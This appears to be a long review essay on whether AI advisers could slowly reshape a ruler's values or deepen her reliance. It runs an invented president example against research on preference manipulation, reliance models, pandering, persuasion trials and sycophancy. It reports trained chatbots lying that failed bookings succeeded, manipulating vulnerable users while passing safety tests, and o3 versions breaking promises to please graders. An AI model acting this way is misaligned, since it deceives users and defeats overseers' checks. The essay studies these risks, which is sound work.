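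A rule based only on the scores and probabilities must treat the two cases alike, so anyone with those intuitions must conclude that it gets one wrong. The difference must come from information that the model omits, such as whether the influence works through lies or whether the energetic Diana understands her situation better. The designers could try to add that information, but then they would have to decide what makes a change of preferences legitimate, which is what they hoped to settle by using the rule. For the president, they would have to decide whether becoming more concerned about security is more like getting off the couch or more like falling for a conspiracy theory.

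### Putting the target out of the AI's reach

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, had argued in 2019 that an AI built to satisfy people's future preferences would try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Everitt and Marcus Hutter had analysed a related problem, feedback tampering, in which a system interferes with the human judgements it is learning from. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues asked what would make such interference impossible.

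Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask, so asking for advice is a sham. They call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can shift, on average, what it ends up learning to want. They call it uninfluenceable if what it learns to want depends only on facts about the world that the learner discovers but can't alter.

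Researchers trained simple software agents on a small grid with a mother, a father, some money and a stethoscope. One agent was "riggable", meaning its own actions could bias what it learned about its goal. When both parents would have said "doctor", this agent learned not to ask either of them. As long as it hadn't asked, it could treat "banker" and "doctor" as equally likely to be the right career, so it went straight to the money. It earned 4.9 by its own estimate, but −0.1 by the reward function its parents would have given it. An adviser might similarly learn not to ask a president questions when her answers would make its work harder.

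An AI told to pursue whatever goal a person will write down in an hour can gain by influencing what the person writes. The proposed cure was to have it pursue the goal the person would have written had nobody switched the AI on, because influencing the person would then gain it nothing. In the experiments, agents with a counterfactual target of this kind went straight to the right career when they already knew what the answer would be.

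This protects the target but not necessarily the president. An adviser that served the wishes she would have had without it would have no reason to change her real wishes to make its task easier. But it might still change them while pursuing that target, or ignore them. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If the president can correct her adviser's goals, she can also be persuaded to correct them in a particular direction, and removing that risk would mean removing her ability to correct them.

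### No clear baseline for a ruler

The counterfactual target, the definition of influence and three of the eight rules all depend on what would have happened without the AI. That is hard even to define for a head of state. Without this AI, civil servants might have written the invented president's briefings and left her at 70, or her security chiefs might have written them and brought her down to 50. She might also have bought a competitor's system that leaned towards 90, which would have left her at 87. Measured against these outcomes, her final weight of 44 is a change of about 26, 6 or 43 points.

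Researchers who study social media have the same difficulty. To measure how a platform's algorithm affects its users, they have compared it with a chronological feed, random recommendations, another platform's algorithm and no platform at all. Each comparison measures a different effect. A chronological feed at least exists, and researchers can run one for a month. Nobody can run the same presidency both with and without the adviser, and if ministries come to depend on the adviser for their daily work, switching it off would cause a crisis that might itself change the president's values.

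It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for an adviser that writes a ruler's morning briefing. Handing her a blank page on the morning of a flood would be an act with serious consequences. If the adviser reported the flood but left out a wrongful arrest, it would be doing nothing about the arrest, yet the omission would still influence her. Even in their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues had to choose what counted as inaction. They chose showing ordinary news and admitted that this was somewhat arbitrary. They think the idea is still useful for analysis, but that designers should be especially careful wherever they can't say what inaction would be, and a ruler's adviser is clearly such a case.

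The baseline may also be bad. A dictator surrounded by frightened courtiers might become more suspicious every year if nobody intervened. Measured against that baseline, an adviser would count as influencing him if it calmed him down, but not if it let his suspicion grow. Yet if it could calm him and chose not to, its developers could hardly say it had no part in what he did next.

### Setting limits instead of a target

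Later papers mostly accept that preferences change but do not agree on what an AI should aim for. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) cites simulations in which a fixed model of people's preferences misled an AI once those preferences had shifted. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) defines earning rewards for acting against users' true preferences as an alignment failure. This standard is hard to apply to the president, because both her first-day and her eighth-year preferences could count as her true ones.

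Kanwal and Tran suggest a different approach. They would let an AI try to improve a person's wellbeing as best it can estimate it, but only within five limits on how it may change her:

- It should not set her immediate wants, practical goals, commitments and values against each other.
- She should still endorse the course of events when she looks back from the end.
- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from a chosen baseline.
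- It should not increase the factual errors on which her preferences depend.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The president's adviser could satisfy several of these and still take her to 44. Her desires don't conflict, and she endorses the outcome. She needn't hold any false beliefs if the adviser works by choosing which true cases she reads about in detail. Keeping her options open might help, though formally she can always dismiss the adviser. The limit on distance from a baseline is most likely to stop the adviser.

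Kanwal and Tran describe part of that limit as a cap on the speed of change, but their formula caps how far her preferences may be from the baseline at each moment. Only a cap on distance is useful against slow influence. Suppose the cap is one point, the baseline is a steady 70, and an adviser moves her 0.6 points away from it each month. The adviser would never exceed a speed limit of one point a month, but would exceed a distance cap of one point in the second month, when she is 1.2 points from the baseline.

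They acknowledge that somebody has to choose the baseline and the size of each limit, and that the right baseline varies. For an AI tutor, it might be a human tutor rather than no teaching. They accept that comparing with no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. They also think the requirements on a system should get stricter as its influence grows, so those on a head of state's adviser would be among the strictest.

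Limits are easier to agree on than a target. People who disagree about how much a president should value liberty might still agree that one supplier's software should not change how much she values it by more than a few points. But a three-point limit would also require an adviser to withhold most of a sound argument that ought to change it by ten.

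## Whether advisers are rewarded for pleasing rulers and deepening their reliance

An adviser that gains nothing by influencing the president may still change her by accident, but it has no reason to try harder when she resists. The 2024 framework showed that an AI scored on a person's satisfaction can raise its score by changing what that person wants. An adviser might also gain more simply, by getting the president to depend on it or telling her what she would like to hear.

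### How advice builds reliance

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that people's freedom to ignore an AI that can only talk makes it safe in a single exchange, but not necessarily over a long relationship. His example is someone who asks an AI assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them. A year later she follows every turn and couldn't work out the route herself, though she still wants to go to the same places.

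Oberman's model runs in rounds. In each round, the person follows the advice with probability ε (epsilon), which is her reliance, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. The adviser's message then changes her reliance for the next round:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η (eta) measures how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ (delta) is the share of reliance that fades each round. η is high for a flattering or habit-forming message and zero for a plain answer. If η is 0.1 and nothing fades, her reliance rises from 40% to 46%. The same message would raise reliance less in someone who already followed most of the advice.

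The adviser's reward in each round is the person's approval. It can answer plainly, which earns full approval for the content, or it can cultivate reliance with a message that is slightly less useful and earns *c* less. It also receives a bonus of αε, because people who rely on an adviser second-guess it less and rate the same answer higher. By cultivating reliance, the adviser gives up some approval now and gets a little more in every later round.

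Whether the investment pays depends on the adviser's patience, which the model represents with a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. Approval one round away counts γ times as much as approval now, approval two rounds away counts γ² times as much, and so on. In a relationship with no fixed end, cultivating is worthwhile at some point only if

γ > *c* / (αη + *c*(1 − δ))

### Fifteen rounds and sixteen

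In Oberman's worked example, α is 1, *c* is 0.1, η is 0.01 and nothing fades, so the threshold is about 0.909. The adviser's γ is 0.95, which is above the threshold, so the adviser is patient enough to cultivate if the relationship lasts.

Suppose the relationship ends after *n* rounds and the person begins with no reliance. Cultivating in the first round costs 0.1 and raises her reliance by 0.01, which brings in an extra 0.01 of approval in each later round. After discounting, the total gain is

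0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^(*n*−1))

This comes to 0.097 for fifteen rounds, slightly less than the cost, and 0.102 for sixteen, slightly more. Cultivating later would leave fewer rounds to recover it. The adviser therefore does best by never cultivating in a fifteen-round relationship and by cultivating only in the first round of a sixteen-round one. If the relationship had no end, the same adviser would cultivate for 64 rounds, until the person followed about 47% of its advice, and then answer plainly forever. With a γ of 0.99, it would cultivate for 229 rounds, until the person followed about 90%.

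A president who consulted her adviser every working day would reach the sixteenth round in her first month, but that number depends on the invented inputs. If cultivating reduced the adviser's reward by 0.05 instead of 0.1, seven rounds would be enough. If 5% of the president's reliance faded every round, the threshold for γ would rise to about 0.952, so an adviser with a γ of 0.95 would never cultivate, however long the president stayed in office. Sceptics who think people soon recover from an adviser's influence could reasonably find this somewhat reassuring.

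The result also depends on the assumption that reliance raises approval, since otherwise the adviser has no reason to build it. The model also assumes that building reliance lowers approval at first, which may make good behaviour look more likely than it is. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. If flattery is popular immediately, building reliance brings no initial loss of approval and perhaps a gain, so even an adviser with no patience will do it.

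Oberman's model covers only deference. He leaves changes in what the person wants to future work. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who infers from a strange detour that there must be traffic ahead and picks a third road. A capable president would presumably do this often.

### What a cap and a memory reset achieve

A government might test an adviser before installing it, find that nobody yet relies on it, and certify it as safe. Oberman proves that such a certificate can't guarantee a limit on the eventual loss of control, because the adviser's later messages change the level of reliance that the government measured. Each message could pass the same test while a ruler's reliance rose from zero to 90%.

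He considers two safeguards that work better. The first is a cap on reliance that the conversation can't alter. Parliament could require the president to make 80% of her decisions without the adviser, so that it could determine at most a fifth of what she did, whatever it recommended. The cap protects her ability to act on her own wishes. An adviser that always recommended what she would have done anyway would cause no harm, but without a cap she might be unable to resist it if it changed.

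A cap still lets the adviser build reliance up to the limit, and even a low limit can permit serious harm over a long period. Suppose the cap is 5%, and every month the adviser recommends abolishing a constitutional protection that nobody could later restore. If the ruler follows 5% of its recommendations at random, the chance that the protection survives her eight years is 0.95^96, or less than 1%. Oberman calls this kind of loss "displacement", because the adviser has already moved the world to a worse state.

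The second safeguard is a reset, which wipes the adviser's memory after a fixed number of rounds and returns the person's reliance to its starting level. In the worked example, a reset every fifteen rounds removes the adviser's reason to cultivate reliance, because it would never gain back what it gave up to do so. But a reset doesn't limit influence between resets, so an adviser could still have a large effect on someone who trusted it from the start or whom it charmed quickly. A reset also can't undo displacement or restore skills lost through disuse.

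A reset is less suitable for a ruler than for a stranger, because engineers can wipe the adviser's memory but not the ruler's. After a hundred useful sessions, she will probably begin the next one trusting it. Oberman allows for this kind of case, in which the adviser has some influence as soon as the session opens. Both safeguards also have drawbacks. A cap blocks good advice along with bad, and a reset erases context that a president managing a war would want the adviser to remember from last week.

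### Telling people what they would like to believe

An adviser doesn't need a long-term plan to please someone. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model an AI that knows more than the person it advises about a fact that matters to her. Its objective includes both accuracy and her perceived welfare, roughly how well off she thinks she is. It therefore tilts its message towards what she would like to believe, even though it has no political aims of its own.

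In a simplified example with invented numbers, the president would like to hear that the surveillance bill will save 80 lives a year. The true figure is 20, and the adviser reports the midpoint, 50. If she doesn't suspect bias, she believes 50, which might be enough to persuade her to sign. If she knows the adviser reports the midpoint, she can double its figure and subtract 80 to get 20.

She still learns less than she would from an honest adviser. If the adviser's figures can be off by up to 5 lives, her estimates can be off by up to 10 because she doubles the figures. Egorov and Sonin find something similar in their model. People who see through the AI filter out its predictable political slant, but they learn less because the AI's messages respond less to the facts. People who underestimate the slant mistake it for information, so their political preferences distort their factual beliefs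 and push them towards more extreme views.

Seeing through the adviser doesn't always help, because in the model a more sophisticated person can be better at interpreting messages but receive worse ones. One possible reason is that an AI must exaggerate more to please someone it expects to discount what it says. Knowledge protects her better, because better-informed people get more informative and less slanted advice. A president who closed down a good intelligence service to save money would therefore also get worse advice from her AI.

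Egorov and Sonin find that the distortion is milder when what a person expects and what she hopes for coincide, as in the echo chambers many people worry about, where chatbots agree with those who are already convinced. It matters most when the two differ, as they would for a president who had promised the surveillance bill to voters but suspected it wouldn't work. Egorov thinks people torn in this way are "probably most likely to reach out to AI", according to *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?* (2026), an article about the research. A head of state may often be in this position, because officials settle the easy questions before they reach her.

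This model holds the person's political preferences fixed while her beliefs change. Her values would change only through some further step, such as spending eight years defending a law that she believed had saved hundreds of people.

### Separating what people want from what they expect

Egorov and Sonin show that examiners can learn how strongly an AI responds to the facts by changing what they tell it about the person asking. This helps because examiners can't change the facts themselves, such as how many lives a bill would save. To vary a president's hopes and expectations separately, they could present the same question from four presidents, covering each combination of wanting the bill to work or fail and expecting it to work or doubting that it will. If the answer changes with the president's hopes alone, that suggests pandering, but a change with her expectations may just reflect what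 she already knows.

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) measured how ChatGPT's memory affects the slant of its political answers. In the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, researchers at Princeton had 160 American users put political questions to their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two other AI models rated the slant of each answer without being told which setting had produced it. Memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

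The preliminary effect is small, about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, though some individual answers moved much further. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off and the most pro-Democratic rating possible with memory on. But Democrats and Republicans differ in both what they believe and what they want, so the audit can't show whether ChatGPT was accommodating users' beliefs or their wants.

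The audit gives some support for memory resets, since the chatbot's answers were less partisan when it couldn't draw on earlier conversations. A reset would do less to curb pandering that starts within a conversation. *AI Pandering*, a study that used invented personas, found that pandering emerges quickly and is strongest when the persona is politically extreme.

### What training has produced

Oberman's model and Egorov and Sonin's both assume what the adviser cares about. Some of the earliest direct evidence on whether training creates such aims came from an experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

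In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

The setting closest to the president's case involved users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking. If they went ahead, they had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, so more users went ahead. It was influencing people in order to earn better ratings afterwards, as the 2024 framework would predict. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

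In another experiment, only 2% of the users in the therapy setting had a weakness for harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and treated nearly everyone else properly. A president is a single user with an unusual job, so tests on ordinary people may reveal little about how an adviser treats her. Common remedies had limited success. Mixing in safety training barely reduced the bad behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another AI to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead.

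These experiments used a model that is weak by today's standards, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The experiments show that training quickly produces manipulative strategies when ratings favour them, but they don't show how often real people's ratings favour them.

An AI's training score often comes from an automated grader, and what the grader rewards may differ from what the people the AI later serves want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested which a model follows when the grader and other people favor different behavior. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, while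 the other set reversed these preferences. Teaching the models the grader's preferences through documents, rather than stating them in the prompt, made the models less likely to suspect a test.

Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke it.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
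|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. An adviser like the late version would please the president only while it thought that pleasing her scored well. If it believed that graders rewarded telling rulers the truth, it might be frank with her. Her satisfaction wouldn't show whether it cared about her wishes, because an adviser that seeks reward and one that tries to help her behave the same way whenever she and the grader want the same thing.

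The tests used unreleased versions of the model on coding and alignment tasks, and Højmark and colleagues note that reward-seeking can depend on the context. A model might reason about graders when a task resembles its training, but please users out of habit in ordinary conversation. A president's AI adviser would do both kinds of work, such as drafting legislation and chatting with her.

The evidence that training can reward pleasing people is stronger than the evidence that it rewards patiently building their reliance. Williams and colleagues observe that current methods maximise short-term outcomes. Training an adviser on ratings of single answers does little to reward giving up approval today for more next year. But developers have a commercial interest in how much people use their products, and training on usage would reward reliance much more directly.

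### Whether one adviser can flatter a ruler and change her

Flattery and reshaping seem to work against each other. An adviser that tells the president she is right tends to entrench her views, as Yarhi-Milo fears, while an adviser that moves her towards 40 has to suggest, at least indirectly, that she has been giving liberty too much weight. But flattery can also increase reliance, because people are more eager to return to a model that flatters them. In the version of their study published in Science, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that sycophantic AI also left people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict. A flattered ruler might become both more stubborn and more dependent.

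An adviser could flatter a ruler while its advice moved her away from her own inclinations. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied 1,500 people making 30 kinds of decision with AI advice. The AI used flattering language and mostly offered points that supported what people were already inclined to do. On average, its advice still moved them away from their initial leanings, perhaps because even a biased list of considerations contains some that a person hadn't thought of. These were single decisions, and the movement was towards moderation, so the experiment doesn't show that an adviser could flatter someone into a new set of values.

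The adviser could also flatter her first and change her values later. Suppose its monthly pull towards a weight of 40 on liberty is 4% multiplied by her reliance. A plain-spoken adviser never flatters her, so her reliance stays at 25% and the pull is 1% a month. A flattering adviser spends the first year praising her love of liberty. By the end of that year, her weight on liberty has risen to 80 and her reliance to 75%, and from then on the adviser pulls her towards 40 by 3% a month.

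| Time in office | Weight on liberty, plain-spoken adviser | Weight on liberty, flattering adviser |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 1 year | 66.6 | 80.0 |
| 2 years | 63.6 | 67.8 |
| 4 years | 58.5 | 53.4 |
| 8 years | 51.4 | 43.1 |

For the first two and a half years, the flattered president cares more about liberty than the president with the plain-spoken adviser. But from her fifty-eighth month on, the flattered president signs the surveillance bill, while the other vetoes it throughout her eight years. Someone who examined both after a year would probably worry about the president who never signs it.

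The example assumes that a year of praise doesn't make her harder to persuade afterwards, but it might. She might also drop the adviser once it stopped agreeing with her, although she could easily miss a change of about a point a month.

An adviser that sought only the president's approval would have no reason to begin the second stage, unless she would be easier to please if she cared less about liberty. It would leave her at 80, reliant and pleased with herself. An adviser that deliberately carried out the full sequence would need some other goal that her new values served. Her values could also shift without any such plan. An adviser trained to please her might also happen to treat bombings as more newsworthy than wrongful arrests. It could then keep praising her judgement while its choice of news slowly changed what she cared about.

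## What experiments show about AI's power to change attitudes and values

The monthly rates in the stories about the invented president are guesses. Researchers have measured how much real people's views change after talking to an AI, though usually over minutes rather than years. Most asked about attitudes, meaning how strongly a person agrees with a position such as raising defence spending. Like a preference, an attitude depends on both beliefs and values, so a change in someone's attitude doesn't show that her values have changed.

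### Fourteen minutes with a persuader

The largest of these tests compared AI systems with human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with an audience of 6,923 people. In three of them, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told the audience whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

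The researchers tried hard to find people who could beat the AI at persuasion. They held a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited the best. They also hired canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers, and recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After the debaters lost, 43 of them came back for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

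| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused (points) | Extra shift the AI caused (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers also estimated each human's persuasiveness separately, and the best individual was still four points short of the AI's average.

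The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Among both humans and AI, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

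These results build on an earlier experiment, also led by Kobi Hackenburg and published in *Science* in 2025. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) summarises its main findings. Conversations dense with information changed attitudes most, and some of the effects lasted for weeks. The way developers trained and instructed a model mattered more than its size or whether it tailored its arguments to the individual. More persuasive models could also be less accurate. The weak effect of tailoring is mildly reassuring about an AI adviser that knows a president well, although no experiment has tested an AI that someone has confided in for years.

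Gietelink Oldenziel suspected that there is only modest room to improve at persuasion, and these results partly support him. The AI beat world-class debaters by about five points out of 100, and it won by writing faster rather than by finding an irresistible argument. But an AI that advised a president every day would have the same speed advantage over her ministers.

### What was left months later

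In September 2026 the researchers asked 2,782 of these people for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Their fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7. When the same people received another £1 four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

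The sceptics' argument depends on how fast the AI's effect fades, which can be roughly estimated from the follow-up. If the effect faded by the same share every month for ten months, the fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 implies a loss of about 17% a month. At that rate, an adviser that pushed the president 0.6 points towards security each month would never move her more than about three and a half points from 70, so she would veto the surveillance bill for as long as she held office.

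The size of that push is invented, however, and a single conversation in the experiments moved people 20 times as far. If 17% of the shift fades each month, an adviser would have to add about 3.4 points a month to bring the president below 50, roughly a quarter of the effect of one 14-minute conversation. Nobody has tested whether a person's fiftieth conversation with an AI moves her a quarter as far as her first. It might not, because she would have heard most of the arguments before. A president's commitment to liberty is also probably firmer than a participant's opinion of a policy proposal.

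The assumption that the effect fades steadily is also doubtful. Opinions might move most of the way back within a week, while a small part of the change lasts for years. An adviser could then build up a large change from many small ones, and researchers can't rule this out by following up on a single date.

### The same facts in a different frame

In 2024, Wise and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change people's minds by appealing to their values instead of giving them new facts. They asked 336 Americans to rate their preferred level of defence spending on an eight-point scale before and after a conversation. One chatbot argued for cuts and another for increases, and both appealed to the careful use of public money. A third stayed neutral. All three used the same budget figures.

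Support for spending fell by 0.44 points among people who talked to the chatbot that favoured cuts, fell by 0.25 among those who talked to the neutral one, and rose by 0.18 among those who talked to the one that favoured increases. Compared with the neutral chatbot, only the one that favoured increases made a statistically significant difference. The two chatbots that took a side also had instructions to persuade people, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the framing from that of ordinary persuasion.

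The three groups didn't differ in their views on schools, crime prevention, science or the environment. If the chatbots had affected how much people cared about thrift in general, those views should have changed too. The conversations therefore seem to have changed a preference about one budget but not the values behind it.

Wise and colleagues also report that some people hardened their views when a chatbot's framing clashed with their values. That would be reassuring about rulers, but their figures give it little support. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favoured cuts, 12 then supported more spending, compared with 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral one. Liberals were supposed to resist the chatbot that argued for more spending, but on the whole they moved towards it, with 37% supporting more spending after talking to it, compared with 13% after the neutral conversation.

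### A change in values that lasted minutes

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports one of the few experiments to measure values directly. In it, 200 American adults wrote advice on three dilemmas that real people had posted online, such as whether to accept a better job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. After advising on each dilemma, they filled in a questionnaire about their own values. For the second dilemma only, 150 of them first talked it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 first read a fixed AI-written text that set out the considerations. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values.

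The questionnaire describes people who care about various things, and participants rate how similar they are to each from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues calculated how much weight each participant gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, relative to social ones, such as security and concern for others. They then compared the change in each chatbot group with the change in the group that read the text. The last two columns of the table show this difference straight after the conversation, in points and then in standard deviations, a measure of how much people normally differ from one another.

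| Chatbot | Shift towards personal values (points) | Shift (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

If values follow a bell curve, a shift of this size would move someone from the 50th percentile to between the 64th and 70th. Most of the shift came from participants valuing achievement and power more, which few people would want to strengthen in a ruler. Participants didn't report caring much less about others.

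The shift had disappeared by the end of the third dilemma, which involved no AI and took about six minutes. The remaining differences ranged from −0.06 to +0.08 points, and none were statistically significant. The whole session typically lasted 29 minutes.

Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's lasting ranking of values, which changes over years, from the values active during a particular judgement. The conversations probably affected only the active values. Sceptics can fairly cite this result, since it is hard to see how a change that fades within minutes could build up over eight years.

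The brevity of a shift is less reassuring if a ruler makes her decisions while it lasts. Suppose the president always discusses a bill with her AI adviser just before she signs or vetoes it. A brief shift could then influence each of these decisions, while a questionnaire the next morning would show the values she had on her first day. The sceptics and their opponents usually overlook this possibility because both are arguing about whether change accumulates.

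The cause of the shift is also uncertain. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading the text, so the extra time for thought may have contributed. How much participants liked the chatbot didn't predict the size of their shift.

An AI that deliberately tried to change values might have a longer-lasting effect. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgements changed those judgements for two weeks. They also cite a 30-minute exercise that psychologists ran without AI, which openly targeted particular values and still had a detectable effect four weeks later. Without trying to, their own chatbots changed values about as much as such exercises usually do at first.

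### Military cadets and their adviser

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied people who had worked with an adviser for much longer. For three months, 62 American military cadets did simulated command exercises with an adviser, which was a talking robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21. Each cadet then faced an imaginary war in which saving more soldiers meant sacrificing more civilians. Of the five options, sacrificing all the civilians would kill the fewest people, 4 million, while sacrificing all the soldiers would kill 6 million.

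After the cadets chose an option, their adviser recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answers, and the share was almost the same with a robot adviser (49%) as with a human one (48%). The adviser then recommended protecting civilians even if more people died in total, and 28 of those 30 changed their answers again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original answer and the other 14 with a different one.

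The dispute about rulers needs evidence on whether values change over months of contact. This experiment can't provide it, because the cadets first faced the dilemma after their three months of contact were over. The experiment also had no group that answered three times without advice, so it can't rule out that some cadets changed their answers simply because they were asked again.

The experiment suggests that a familiar adviser can change many people's answers to a life-and-death question within minutes, and can change them back just as fast. Anyone who reverses twice in one sitting was probably unsure how to apply her existing values and hadn't acquired new ones. By the end, about a third of the cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start, and only one was less so. Most had already leaned towards protecting civilians, so this fits the sceptics' view that advice lasts when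 it agrees with what a person already cares about. But the advice to protect civilians also came last, which might explain the result equally well.

Few cadets said they were just following the adviser. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet on average the robot changed the cadets' answers about as much as the human did, so a general distrust of machines may offer little protection.

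### Why the experiments on flattery seem to disagree

Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic AI made people more certain that they were right in a personal conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann found instead that a flattering AI moved people away from their initial leanings, bringing the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. They also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom predicted that the AI would push people further apart.

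The AI in Conlon and Schwardmann's study gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, yet it drew people's views closer together. A more sycophantic version did this less, but it didn't leave people further apart than those who had no AI. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary version also made people slightly more accurate.

Much of the disagreement may come from what each study compared. Conlon and Schwardmann compared advice from an AI with no advice. As they point out, Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with one instructed not to be. Both results can be true if a flattering adviser is better than none and worse than a frank one. The studies also covered different subjects, and someone in a quarrel has more reason to want to be right than someone dividing up an investment.

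Even in quarrels, the effect of a sycophantic AI may depend on what it is compared with. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in a 1,099-person experiment on conflicts. After one conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI were no more likely to blame the other person in the conflict, and no less likely to consider that person's point of view, than people who had talked to the neutral one.

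A president would face both kinds of decision. A flattering adviser might moderate her views when she divides a budget between police and hospitals, but when she decides how to treat a rival who has called her a puppet, it might tell her she is right to be angry. The second kind matters more for liberty because rulers often quarrel with people who have a right to oppose them.

### Whether the effects build up

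*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to measuring what regular use does. The researchers, working in collaboration with OpenAI, asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and analysed the 981 who did so reliably. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI, a human or both to talk to about personal issues. The share who would choose an AI rose from 25% to 32%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82% to 77%.

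The change depended on what people talked about. Among those told to discuss personal matters, the share choosing an AI rose from 32% to 43%. It rose almost as much among those who could discuss anything, but didn't rise among those who had to discuss non-personal subjects. An AI adviser that only drafted budgets might therefore win less of a president's trust than one she also talked to about her worries.

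Shi and colleagues measured these preferences only at the beginning and the end, so they can't show whether the change grew steadily or happened in the first few days. Two shorter experiments in the same paper suggest it could have happened quickly. After one five-minute conversation about an emotional experience, 70% of the people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human stranger. That difference is larger than the change over the four weeks, although the questions weren't the same.

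Ibrahim and colleagues took more frequent measurements during a three-week study in which 1,364 Americans either talked to an AI about personal problems every other day or had no AI. Most people still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with a sycophantic AI than among those with a neutral one. The difference appeared early and then stayed about the same size. Users' feeling that the AI understood them kept growing, even though the AI remembered nothing between conversations. Users of the sycophantic AI didn't become more certain of their own views, and they were no less open to the possibility of being wrong than users of the neutral AI.

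Reliance also seems to increase with use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to an AI about their relationships on five consecutive days. With each session, people became slightly more willing to take the AI's advice and thought it more competent, whether or not it had any information about them. By the end, people in two of the three groups had become less comfortable asking humans for advice. Because every group used an AI, the experiment can't show how much of this came from the AI and how much from thinking about their relationships for five days.

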